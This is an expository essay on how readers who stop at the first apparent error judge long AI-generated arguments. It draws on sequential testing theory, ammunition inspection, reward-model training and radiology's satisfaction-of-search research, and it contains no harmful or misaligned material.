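# Stopping at the First Error When People Judge Long AI-Generated Arguments

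## What first-error rejection is, and which arguments and flaws it meets

In first-error rejection, a reader goes through an argument in some order, stops at the first apparent flaw, and rejects the whole argument. Teachers, referees and lawyers have always judged some work this way. It matters for AI because AI systems now write proofs, reports and chains of reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and developers use people's judgements of that writing to measure and train the systems. When readers stop early, nothing after the stopping point contributes to the measurement or the training.

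Suppose a town asks an AI system whether its reservoir will last through a summer without rain. The system answers in eight steps (town and figures are invented):

1. On 1 June the reservoir holds 900 million litres.
2. The town has 30,000 residents.
3. Each resident uses 150 litres of reservoir water a day, so the town draws 4.5 million litres a day.
4. Evaporation takes another 1.5 million litres a day.
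5. The reservoir therefore loses 6 million litres a day.
6. From 1 June to 31 August is 92 days.
7. Over the summer the loss comes to 552 million litres.
8. That leaves 348 million litres. The pumps need 200 million, so the town will not run short.

Now let step 3 go wrong, or seem to, in four different ways.

- It reads "4.5 million litres a week". This is a typo. Step 5 adds the figure as a daily one, and nothing further down changes.
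- It multiplies badly and gets 4.8 million. Steps 5, 7 and 8 inherit the mistake, but the corrected sum and the uncorrected one both leave the pumps well supplied.
- It counts the residents and forgets a paper mill that takes 6 million litres a day from the same reservoir. The true loss is 12 million litres a day, and the pumps fail before the end of July.
- Nothing is wrong with it, but the reader remembers that people in this town use 210 litres a day and takes the 150 for a blunder. The other 60 litres come from a borehole. (At 210 litres the reservoir would end the summer too low for the pumps, so the reader believes the blunder is serious.)

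A reader who stops at step 3 and rejects the answer every time is right only about the mill.

An apparent flaw is anything the reader takes for an error, whether or not it is one. The forgotten mill is a fatal flaw, a real error that leaves the conclusion unsupported and has no easy repair. The bad multiplication is a repairable flaw because someone can correct it and the conclusion survives, and the typo is the mildest example of this kind. A false rejection is turning down an argument that is sound or easily repaired, and a miss is accepting one that contains a fatal flaw.

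People who grade AI-written mathematics make much the same distinction. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the overall argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) classify each suspected error as substantial, minor or not real. The last label is useful because AI judges sometimes mark correct proofs as wrong. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 items that an AI judge had flagged as errors and found three of the proofs correct. The judge had compared those three with a longer proof and marked them down for omitting a case that the statement did not require.

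Fatal flaws in AI writing can be hard to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes "fluently wrong" proofs, in which most of the text is fine but a few essential claims are unjustified. All eight proofs that the paper audits failed because of an unsupported premise. Even a grader who notices such a gap may treat it as minor. The AI grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) often treated a false universal claim as mere "missing justification" and gave partial credit to a proof whose whole method had failed.

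### Order, threshold, and the jump to the whole

First-error rejection bundles together three choices, and a reader can change any one of them while keeping the others.

One is the order of reading, which determines which flaw turns up first and so which one is recorded as the error. Most people presumably start at the top, but a hydrologist might go straight to steps 3 and 4, where the figures come from outside, and leave the subtraction for last. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sorts failed AI proofs by the first error that an automatic checker meets, and likens this to a compiler's first error report. A syntax error in a program may hide a type error, which may in turn hide an undeclared variable. Many of the failed proofs, especially from weaker models, contained both syntactic and logical mistakes.

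Another is the threshold for calling something a flaw. Nie and colleagues point out that it has to depend on the use, because an error that is harmless in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production. In a study by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 acted as verifier and rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or notation. A smaller, more lenient model rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5. Human thresholds also shift. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) kept renegotiating the line between a minor imprecision and a substantive error, and once an answer felt useful and on topic, they became less likely to check its details.

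A reader can justify rejecting a whole argument over one flaw in two ways. The conclusion may depend on the faulty step, in which case the rejection is a matter of logic. Or the flaw may be evidence about the author, since someone who got this wrong has probably got other things wrong too. Common law has a maxim for the second reason, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything). In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries it was a mandatory presumption against a witness who had lied, but many common-law jurisdictions now refuse to apply it categorically.

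In a well-known case, mathematicians were wrong to dismiss a proof because of an error in it. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer and private scholar, published a solution to Gauss's problem of which number systems of a certain kind have unique factorisation. For years mathematicians did not accept it, mainly because Heegner had quoted a passage from Heinrich Weber that they knew to be incorrect. The proof never used that result, and Harold Stark, whose own proof was accepted in the 1960s, later indicated that the gap in Heegner's was minor.

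### Conjunctive and cumulative arguments

Whether the jump is logical depends on how the argument's steps support its conclusion. The reservoir answer is a conjunctive argument, meaning that its conclusion needs every step to hold. An example of a cumulative argument is a forecast that the economy will recover next year because the leading indicators are up, the public mood is confident, and businesses need to make large capital improvements. If the public mood turns out to be gloomy, the forecast is weaker but not refuted, because two reasons remain. The reader has to consider those two before judging the forecast.

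The forecast example is James Freeman's. *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage* (Hitchcock, 2015) uses it to discuss what logic textbooks call linked and convergent arguments, which correspond roughly to conjunctive and cumulative ones. In 1868 the philosopher C. S. Peirce illustrated the contrast with a chain and a cable, an image that gave *From the Chain to the Cable* (Haack, 2020) its title. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable can hold even if its fibres are slender, provided there are enough of them and they are closely connected. Peirce thought philosophy should build its arguments like cables, as the successful sciences did, and complained that Descartes had modelled it on the chain of a mathematical proof.

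Freeman wanted to spot linked arguments in advance because refuting one premise of a linked argument refutes the whole argument, which spares evaluators from examining the rest. Hitchcock accepts this up to a point but warns that it encourages "premature dismissal". In his example, an advisor tells a student that the intermediate logic course requires either credit in the introductory course or enrolment in level 3 or 4 of a philosophy programme, and that she meets both requirements. The student replies that she is still in level 2. The advisor's premise is false and the argument as stated fails, but it would be silly to conclude that she may not take the course, since her credit in the introductory course is enough. An evaluator who has refuted a premise should still check whether the argument works once the premise is corrected.

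Real texts are also hard to sort into conjunctive and cumulative arguments. One strand of a cumulative argument can itself be a small conjunctive one, and *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) allows that there may be no fact of the matter about which type a given argument belongs to. Separate supports also don't simply add up. Hitchcock borrows from John Pollock the case of a community whose members tend to confirm each other's statements only when they are making them up. In that community, two agreeing testimonies are worth less than one. A milder version of this probably holds when a single AI system wrote all the supports in a report. If it invented the evidence for one, that is some reason to doubt its evidence for the others, even if the supports are logically independent.

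### Verdict, measurement, training signal

The same act of stopping can be harmless or damaging depending on what the judgement is for.

When the only decision is whether to accept or reject a conjunctive argument, one fatal flaw is enough to reject it. Nie and colleagues build this rule into an AI filter that screens AI-written solutions before experts see them. One component proposes possible errors, and another estimates the probability that each is substantial. The solution's rejection score is the largest of those probabilities, so the filter rejects a solution for a single substantial error but not for any number of minor ones.

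They also work out what the filter's mistakes do to the experts' workload. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are valid, *f* the share of valid ones that the filter falsely rejects, and *m* the share of invalid ones that it misses. For every valid solution that gets through, experts then have to review

1 + (1 − *p*)*m* / (*p*(1 − *f*))

solutions in all. If one solution in ten is valid, having no filter means ten reviews for each valid solution. On one set of competition problems, with false rejections held to 5%, the filter caught about 70% of the invalid solutions; at one valid solution in ten, that would bring the ten reviews down to just under four. Nie and colleagues cap false rejections first and only then minimise misses, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare and a discarded one may be a discovery. An expert who reviews a missed error will at least have the chance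 to find it, whereas nobody looks again at what the filter threw away.

A reader who stops at an error in step 3 cannot measure how many errors the whole argument contains or how bad they are. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had judges grade AI answers to a mathematical olympiad. The judges marked each solution out of seven, with partial credit for real progress, and separately noted the first instance of faulty or badly explained reasoning. *SnapJudge* (2026) uses an AI judge to score, from 0 to 10, how much work it would take to make a proof correct. Proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw averaged 7.1. Proofs that reviewers had described as correct averaged 4.2, which on this scale is about the score for a real gap that a careful reader can fix in a line. On that evidence, someone who rejects a proof at the first gap of any size will reject many that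 competent reviewers found acceptable.

The third use is as a training signal. Human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), so developers collect a limited number and train a reward model to stand in for the raters. A person sees two answers, *y* and *y′*, to the same prompt *x* and marks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)) is close to 1 when the person preferred *y*. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on Atari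 games and robots, which Ouyang and colleagues scaled up to language models in 2022.

In this basic form, the only human input the reward model receives is the choice. A rejection over a typo in step 3 therefore gives it the same signal as a rejection over the missing paper mill. Even a correct rejection can teach the wrong lesson if the reader stopped at a trivial error before reaching the fatal flaw. Kong and colleagues say that AI-written proofs often contain minor errors before the one that matters, which is why they required their experts to read to the end. They also measured something similar in AI verifiers. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but only 55% when its explanation also had to match the experts'.

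### Why readers stop early

Checking the reservoir answer takes a few minutes, but a long proof or literature review that an AI system produces in moments may take much longer to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) observes that a checker may have to read the original sources, reproduce a result or consult another expert, even if the work turns out to be sound. The effort doesn't depend on length alone. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026), some checks need only a skim while others need deep engagement with the argument's logic, and each new reader who wants to verify the work has to repeat the effort. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which reports a counterexample found with the help of GPT-5.4 Pro, describes the human review as "extremely tedious" because the argument was so long and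 intricate. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), the cheapest models wrote a misinformation article for about a tenth of a cent, and checking it cost over 20 cents. An AI agent did the checking, so these figures don't include human time.

Researchers in scalable oversight try to close this gap with methods that help people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one approach, which is to split a hard-to-judge task into parts that people can check, then combine those judgements to judge the whole. It is unclear whether this works for loosely defined research tasks, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

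People who stop at the first flaw read a bad argument only up to that point and can spend the time saved on the next argument. Under some conditions, which the theory of sequential testing specifies exactly, stopping early loses nothing. Otherwise, it biases judgment towards whatever appears early in the text and whatever is easiest to mistake for an error.

There is some direct evidence that raters leave AI text unfinished. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred pairs of AI responses so that 300 raters had to uncover the words with a mouse as they read. Raters rarely skipped words near the start of a response but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues conjecture that people recognise the worse response early and stop bothering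 to read it. Applying the result to long arguments takes an inference, because the responses were only about 130 or 140 words long and the raters were choosing the more helpful one, not looking for a flaw in a proof. Pairs of raters who agreed had uncovered 58% of the words and pairs who disagreed 57%, so a developer who monitored only agreement between raters would not have noticed the skipping.

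## Factory inspection and sequential tests: when stopping early loses nothing

During the Second World War, statisticians advising the US military on ammunition testing worked out when an inspector can safely stop early. A standard inspection plan fixed in advance how many items to test from a lot and how many failures would mean rejecting it. Inspectors sometimes stopped early because the failures had already reached the limit, so the remaining items could not change the result. They also stopped when a lot looked very good or very bad and they felt justified in stopping before the count had settled the matter. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* recounts that the Navy asked the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University, whether inspectors were right to stop on such an impression and, if so, what rule they should follow.

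A reader who rejects an argument at its first apparent flaw could be in either situation. If the flaw is certainly real and fatal, reading the remaining steps could not change the verdict. If the reader only suspects that it is, the rejection rests on incomplete evidence, and its reliability depends on how often the reader is wrong.

### Curtailed inspection and plans that allow no defects

In curtailed inspection, the inspector stops as soon as the remaining items cannot change the verdict. Kundu's *Curtailed Sampling Plans* gives the example of a plan that tests 100 items and rejects the lot if five or more are defective. The inspector can stop at the fifth defective item, or at the 96th good one, because at most four can then be defective.

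A curtailed plan always reaches the same verdict as the full-sample plan on the same sequence of items. The two plans therefore have the same operating characteristic, meaning that they accept a lot with the same probability at every possible defect rate, as Cohen (1969) showed in *Curtailed Attribute Sampling*. *Curtailed Sampling for Case-Control Studies* recommends the method to researchers who compare matched pairs of people, because the test keeps its full power and never needs a larger sample than the fixed-size version.

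When the limit is a single defective item, the inspector can reject the lot at the first one. In 1986 the US Department of Defense adopted such "accept-on-zero" plans for sampling inspections. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, the military standard that sets them out, a lot is acceptable "only if no nonconforming units are found" in the sample.

According to Liuzza and Pap's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*, the department reasoned that a small fault in a $5 part can disable a $5 million system, and that by tolerating a few defects it had led its suppliers to think defects were fine. It wanted defect rates between 1 and 100 per million. At 100 per million, a sample of 50 items contains a defective one about once in 200 lots, so finding one is good evidence that the lot is worse than that. A sample with no defects is much weaker evidence that a lot is good, because a lot with 1% defective items still passes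 a 50-item test about 60% of the time. Liuzza and Pap concede that plans that allow a few defects are better at separating good lots from bad ones, and they defend accept-on-zero mainly for its effect on suppliers.

After one defect, the department withholds acceptance of the lot but doesn't necessarily reject it. The supplier has to act, and the two sides then decide whether to reject the lot, rework it or sort it item by item. ASTM, a standards organisation, still publishes plans based on the military standard, but not for destructive tests or for products that can't feasibly be sorted. So the strict rule in factories has a second stage, which limits the damage from a false rejection. A rater who marks an AI answer as the worse of two usually has no such stage.

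### Less reading for the same verdict

Stopping at the first flaw in an argument is curtailed inspection with a limit of one, provided that every flaw is fatal, the reader raises no false alarms, and only a verdict is needed. A reader who stops at the first flaw then reaches the same verdict as one who reads the whole argument, because both reject it if they find at least one flaw. Their verdicts agree even if they overlook some flaws, as long as both would overlook the same ones.

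To see how much reading this saves, suppose an argument has *n* steps and each is flawed with probability *q*, independently of the others. The reader sees step 1 for certain, step 2 with probability 1 − *q*, step 3 with probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. If the reader spots every flaw, the expected number of steps read is the sum of these probabilities:

(1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*) / *q*

With 50 steps and a 5% flaw rate, that is about 18.5 steps, so the reader skips nearly two thirds of the text.

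Stopping at the first error saves time only on flawed arguments, since a reader has to finish a sound one. At a flaw rate of 5% per step, 92% of 50-step arguments contain at least one flaw. At 0.1% per step, only about 5% do, and the average number of steps read rises to 48.8. First-error rejection therefore saves less time as AI writing gets more reliable.

A reader who can check the steps in any order can save more time. The best order ranks steps by their probability of failure divided by the time needed to check them, highest first. Suppose two assumptions in the invented reservoir answer need outside evidence. Comparing the starting water level with the water company's records takes 10 minutes and has a 20% chance of exposing a fatal flaw. Finding out whether any factory draws on the reservoir takes an hour and has a 30% chance.

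- Water level first: 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 58 minutes on average.
- Factory first: 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 67 minutes on average.

The reader should check the water level first, even though it is less likely to be wrong, because each minute spent on it has a 2% chance of finding an error, compared with 0.5% for the factory check.

The rule works for any number of steps because swapping two neighbouring checks, *a* and *b*, doesn't change the cost of the others. On average, checking *a* first costs *c*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ)*c*_b, and checking *b* first costs *c*_b + (1 − *p*_b)*c*ₐ. The first sum is smaller exactly when *p*ₐ/*c*ₐ is larger than *p*_b/*c*_b, so repeated swaps sort the whole list from the highest ratio to the lowest. This assumes that failures are independent and that the reader can check each step without having checked the ones before it, which is often untrue of a proof.

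The order of checking doesn't affect the verdict, but readers who follow the efficient order will record a disproportionate number of flaws that are easy to find.

### False alarms add up with length

The least plausible condition is that readers raise no false alarms. Let *d* be the probability that a reader flags a flawed step on reaching it, and *f* the probability that they flag a sound one. *f* can also include repairable flaws that the reader treats as fatal. A sound argument passes only if the reader raises no false alarm in any of its *n* steps, which has probability (1 − *f*)^*n*.

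Now take an argument with exactly one fatal flaw. The reader accepts it only by missing the flaw and also raising no false alarm on the other *n* − 1 steps, which has probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)^(*n*−1). What makes a verdict useful is how much more often the reader rejects flawed arguments than sound ones. The catch rate minus the false-rejection rate is

[1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)^(*n*−1)] − [1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*] = (*d* − *f*)(1 − *f*)^(*n*−1)

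A reader who catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags only 1% of sound steps seems fairly good. On long arguments they do badly:

| Steps | Sound arguments rejected | Arguments with one flaw rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 72.6% | 0.63 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 81.7% | 0.42 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 95.9% | 0.09 |

At 200 steps the reader rejects nearly everything, so a rejection carries almost no information. At 50 steps, if half the arguments are sound and the rest have one flaw each, about a third of the rejected arguments are sound. To do as well at 50 steps as at 10, the reader would have to wrongly flag only about one sound step in 500.

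Even the correct rejections are partly luck. If the flaw is equally likely to be at any of the 50 steps, the reader stops at the actual flaw in only 55% of flawed arguments. In another 26%, they reject the argument because of a false alarm at a different step. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often rejected invalid proofs for reasons that did not match the experts'. False alarms would produce such mismatches, although other things could also explain them.

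These figures assume that the reader's mistakes are independent from one step to the next and that *d* and *f* stay constant. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Readers get tired, and false alarms probably cluster, because someone who objects to a piece of notation may object every time it appears. Clustering helps sound arguments on average: if a reader wrongly flags 2% of steps in half of the documents and none in the rest, 68% of sound 50-step arguments survive instead of 61%. But all the false rejections then fall on the first half. If a style of writing distinguishes those documents, I expect training on the verdicts to discourage that style, whether or not it is related to soundness.

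### Wald's test: weighing the evidence before stopping

In Milton Friedman's account, quoted in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Navy captain Garret Schuyler complained that fixed-size tests wasted ammunition. Schuyler said a "wise and seasoned ordnance officer" would see after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that one method was obviously better or worse. The Statistical Research Group responded with a rule for deciding how much evidence is enough.

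Friedman and Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, suspected that a test designed to end early could beat the standard ones. Friedman thought they could work out the mathematics themselves, but Wallis doubted it, and they took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) quotes Wallis's recollection. Wald was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. The next day he phoned to say the idea made sense, but such tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. The day after that, he phoned to say they were more powerful and he could explain how to make them.

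Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* credits Dodge and Romig with inspection schemes from 1929 that took a second sample only if the first was equivocal. In Wald's later version, described in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), one reconsiders the evidence after every observation and keeps accumulating cases until the total evidence is strong enough to decide.

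The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, *H*₀ and *H*₁. After each observation, the tester computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything observed so far if *H*₁ is true, divided by its probability if *H*₀ is true. The tester also chooses two acceptable risks: α, the risk of rejecting *H*₀ when it is true, and β, the risk of accepting it when *H*₁ is true. The rule is then:

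- reject *H*₀ once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α;
- accept *H*₀ once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α);
- otherwise, take another observation.

Suppose a good lot of shells has 1% duds and a bad lot has 10%, and the tester allows a 5% risk of rejecting a good lot and a 5% risk of accepting a bad one. After each shell, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the lot is bad divided by their probability if it is good. The tester rejects the lot if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Each dud multiplies the ratio by 10, and each working shell multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If the first shell is a dud, the ratio is 10 and testing continues. If the second is also a dud, the ratio reaches 100 and the tester rejects the lot. If the first 31 shells all work, the tester accepts it. A fixed-size test with the same risks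 needs 61 shells, whereas Wald's approximate formulas give averages for the sequential test of about 37 shells for a good lot and 18 for a bad one.

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test under either hypothesis. Armitage points out that this guarantee covers only the two hypotheses the tester chose. The test usually takes longest when the truth lies between them, and individual runs can be very long.

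Rejecting an argument at its first flagged error is a special case of Wald's test. If a reader never flags a sound step, a sound argument never gets a flag. One flag therefore makes the likelihood ratio infinite, which is enough to reject the argument however small the acceptable risks of error are.

When a reader sometimes raises false alarms, one flag is weak evidence of a flaw. For the reader with *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.01, the probability of a flag on step 1 is 1% if a 50-step argument is sound and about 2.4% if it has a single flaw at a random step. These probabilities are close because step 1 is probably fine even in the flawed argument. Their ratio is 2.4, far short of 19. In a 10-step argument it would be 7.9.

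A second look at the flagged step helps much more. If another reader with the same rates checks it independently and also flags it, the ratio rises to about 99. If readers reject an argument only when both flag the same step, and otherwise read on, false rejections at 50 steps fall from 39.5% to 0.5%, but the catch rate also falls, from 82% to 49%. The catch rate minus the false rejection rate improves from 0.42 to 0.49 at 50 steps but worsens from 0.63 to 0.49 at 10 steps. The real benefit may be larger, because someone examining a single step would presumably be more careful than someone working through fifty, or smaller, because two readers with the same misconception will confirm each other's false alarms.

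### What the optional stopping theorem protects

A stopping rule determines when to stop checking, based only on what the checker has seen so far. The optional stopping theorem applies to martingales, which are running totals whose expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Under certain conditions, the expected total when the gambler stops equals the total at the start, whichever stopping rule the gambler uses.

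The conditions matter because a gambler who can play indefinitely and borrow without limit will eventually come out ahead in a fair game. *The Martingale Stopping Theorem* gives a version by Doyle and Snell that rules this out by assuming that the world contains a finite amount of money and that the player must stop after winning all of it or going that far into debt. Someone checking a document always meets the conditions because the document ends.

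To apply the theorem to reading, start a score at zero. At each step, add 1 if the step contains an error, and subtract *q* whether it does or not. The expected change is zero, so the expected score is still zero when the reader stops. It follows that

expected errors found = *q* × expected steps read

This is Wald's identity, which *Lecture 18* derives from the theorem in the same way. In the example with 50 steps and a 5% error rate, the reader finds an average of 0.923 errors in an average of 18.46 steps read. Dividing the errors by the steps gives exactly 0.05, so stopping at the first error has not distorted the relation between the two averages.

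The theorem guarantees very little else. It doesn't make the error rate in a single partly read document a fair estimate, and it doesn't keep an ordinary significance test valid when someone keeps checking the result. If the reader flags sound steps by mistake, the identity holds for apparent flaws and not for real ones. It also doesn't apply to a reader who skims ahead, notices a problem on the last page, and then chooses where to stop.

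### Estimating an error rate from readers who stop

Suppose a developer wants to know how often an AI system makes a mistake, and has only records from readers who stopped at the first one. If the first error is at step *K*, the obvious estimate is one error in *K* steps, or 1/*K*. Averaging this over many long documents gives

*q* ln(1/*q*) / (1 − *q*)

For a true error rate of 5%, the average is about 0.158, more than three times too high. Cutting the documents off at 50 steps and scoring the clean ones as zero only lowers the average to about 0.156.

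Documents with an error at step 1 cause much of the distortion. One in twenty documents has such an error, and each enters the average as an error rate of 100%, so together they contribute 0.05, which already equals the true rate. The distortion is proportionally larger for better systems. At a true rate of 1%, the average of 1/*K* is about 4.7%, so a system that makes a fifth as many errors appears to make almost a third as many.

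One remedy, which follows from Wald's identity, is to divide the total number of errors found in all the documents by the total number of steps read. For curtailed inspection, Cohen derives this ratio as the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the defect rate that makes the recorded results most probable. A thousand 50-step documents with a 5% error rate per step would give about 923 errors in 18,460 steps. Stopping early loses only some precision. By Cohen's variance formula, the standard error would be about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.10 if the readers had finished every document.

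This works if every step in every document has the same chance of error. Suppose instead that half of the documents have an error rate of 2% and the other half 8%. The true average is still 5%, but readers get further into the better documents, so those supply more of the steps and the pooled estimate is only about 3.7%. Errors concentrated near the end of each document would also bias it downwards.

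Wald dealt with a similar selection effect in his work on aircraft. According to Conversable Economist, the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on planes returning from combat. Wald assumed that hits fell evenly over the planes, so a part with few hits among the survivors was one where a hit tended to bring the plane down. Late steps in first-error records also come only from survivors, the documents in which the reader found no earlier error.

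The other remedy is to keep reading until the *r*-th error, where *r* is at least 2. Let *K* now be the position of that error. Haldane (1945), in *On a Method of Estimating Frequencies*, proved that (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it equals the true rate on average. For example, if the third error is at step 41, the estimate is 2/40, or 5%, rather than 3/41.

Subtracting one accounts for the last step read, which is always an error because the reader stops there under the rule. The other *K* − 1 steps contain *r* − 1 errors, and every arrangement of them is equally likely. Given *K*, the chance that step 1 is an error is therefore (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1). The average of this chance over all possible values of *K* must equal *q*.

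*Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation* (Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha, 2020) extends this reasoning to other stopping rules by counting the sequences of results that lead to each stopping point. The method can handle a document that ends before the *r*-th error. If a reader stops at the second error or after 50 steps, whichever comes first, the estimated error rate is 0 with no errors, 1/50 with one, and 1/(*K* − 1) if the second error is at step *K*. This estimate is unbiased for each document, so a plain average over documents is also unbiased, even if some documents are much better than others. At a 5% error rate, the reader checks about 33 steps on average, compared with 18.5 when stopping at the first error under the same 50-step limit. The individual estimates are very noisy, and the method still assumes a constant error rate within each document.

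Applying Haldane's formula at the first error would be pointless, because the estimate would ignore everything read after step 1. The formula gives 0 for every document whose first error comes after step 1. When the error is at step 1, it gives 0/0, which the path-counting method resolves to 1. The average is unbiased, but only because it is the share of documents that begin with an error.

Armitage also notes that when errors are rare, Haldane's rule, now usually called inverse binomial sampling, keeps the uncertainty at a roughly constant proportion of the error rate. Because the rule fixes the number of errors, the reader reads more when errors are scarce. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) uses the same kind of sampling because no fixed sample size can meet its accuracy targets at every possible rate.

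### Whether the stopping rule changes the evidence

Statisticians disagree about whether a correction like Haldane's is necessary. Suppose Ana and Ben each read 40 steps of a long AI-written report, and each finds a single error, at step 40. Ana had planned to read exactly 40 steps, while Ben had planned to stop at the first error. Statisticians disagree about whether Ana and Ben have learned the same thing about the error rate.

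A Bayesian would say that both readers have learned the same thing about the error rate *q*. The probability of 39 sound steps followed by an error is *q*(1 − *q*)³⁹ whatever the plan, and the plan itself adds no information about *q*. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats all error rates as equally plausible, both readers should now be about 93% confident that the rate is below 10%.

A frequentist significance test gives Ana and Ben different results. The p-value is the probability that the reader's procedure would produce a result at least this favourable if the error rate were 10%. For Ana, that means at most one error in 40 steps, which has a probability of 8.0%. For Ben, it means at least 39 steps without an error, which has a probability of 1.6%. At the usual 5% threshold, Ben can reject the 10% hypothesis and Ana can't.

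Bayesians and frequentists disagree about whether results that nobody observed should affect how we interpret the observed result. Bayesians find it odd that Ben's private intentions could matter. Frequentists reply that ignoring intentions makes it easy to mislead people. For example, a tester who runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, will reject a true hypothesis about 19% of the time. Armitage describes the conflict without settling it. He notes that if inference should depend only on the likelihood, inverse sampling needs no separate theory of estimation.

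The dispute matters less when many documents share an error rate. Multiplying their likelihoods and choosing the rate that maximizes the product again gives total errors over total steps read. Neither side would average 1/*K*. The Bayesian answer still depends on a reasonable prior and a correct model of the reader, and a model that ignores false alarms will be wrong under any stopping rule.

Anytime-valid tests address the frequentist concern without requiring a stopping rule fixed in advance. Suppose a developer claims that an AI system makes errors in at most 1% of steps. A checker starts with a score of 1 and uses the same factors as in the ammunition example, multiplying the score by 10 for each error and by 0.90/0.99 for each sound step. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (0.90/0.99) = 1, so the score is a martingale. At lower error rates,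 the score tends to fall.

Suppose the checker rejects the claim if the score ever reaches 20. If the claim is true, the expected score at that point, or at any earlier cut-off, is at most 1 by the optional stopping theorem. Since the score is never negative, an average of at most 1 means it can be 20 or more at most one time in twenty. The chance of ever wrongly rejecting the claim is therefore at most 5%, even if the checker looks after every step and stops whenever they like, a result known as Ville's inequality. The checker usually needs more data than they would for a fixed-size test planned in advance, and the guarantee still assumes that the errors they count are real.

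## Radiologists, referees and code reviewers: what people miss after a first finding

Haldane's method needs a reader who keeps going after the first error and is just as likely to spot the next one. Radiologists have suspected since the 1960s that people don't read X-rays that way. A radiologist who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss another in the same image, even one that radiologists usually find when it appears alone. In *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) write that these misses make up to a third of the errors in some kinds of radiological reading.

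The effect is called "satisfaction of search" because the researchers who first described it thought radiologists felt satisfied once they had a diagnosis and stopped looking. If so, it is the visual counterpart of first-error rejection, and reading to the end would prevent it. But people may also keep looking and still miss things. In that case, telling them to read to the end, as Kong and colleagues told their experts, would recover only some of the later errors. Experiments on radiologists, journal referees and programmers all bear on this, though only the referees were judging anything like a long argument.

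### Do radiologists stop looking?

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues ran the first laboratory test in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They took images with a real abnormality and made a copy of each with a simulated nodule added elsewhere. They scored only responses to the real abnormality, which was identical in both versions. Readers detected it less accurately when the nodule was present.

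The next year, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, timed ten observers. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, the observers found the nodule at 18 seconds and the real abnormality at 25. They spent the same total time on images with two lesions, one or none, which is hard to square with the idea that a find ends the search. (False alarms came later, at 33 seconds on average, so looking for longer has a cost too.)

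Eye tracking also seemed to count against the idea that radiologists miss abnormalities because they stop searching early. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, recorded the gaze of 20 radiologists. Theyqlooked at the area around the real abnormality for 9.4 seconds when a nodule was present and they missed the abnormality, and for 9.5 seconds when there was no nodule and they found it. Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, tested the reverse effect with eight radiologists, using images where the real abnormalities made subtle nodules harder to detect. The radiologists had looked directly at most of the nodules they missed. By 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* called the idea that search ends early simply incorrect.

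Total time is a poor measure of searching, though, because it includes time spent examining the first find. In 2013 Berbaum and colleagues studied chest CT scans, which are stacks of slices, so they could time different parts of a scan separately. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, so the total hardly changed even though the rest of the scan got less attention.

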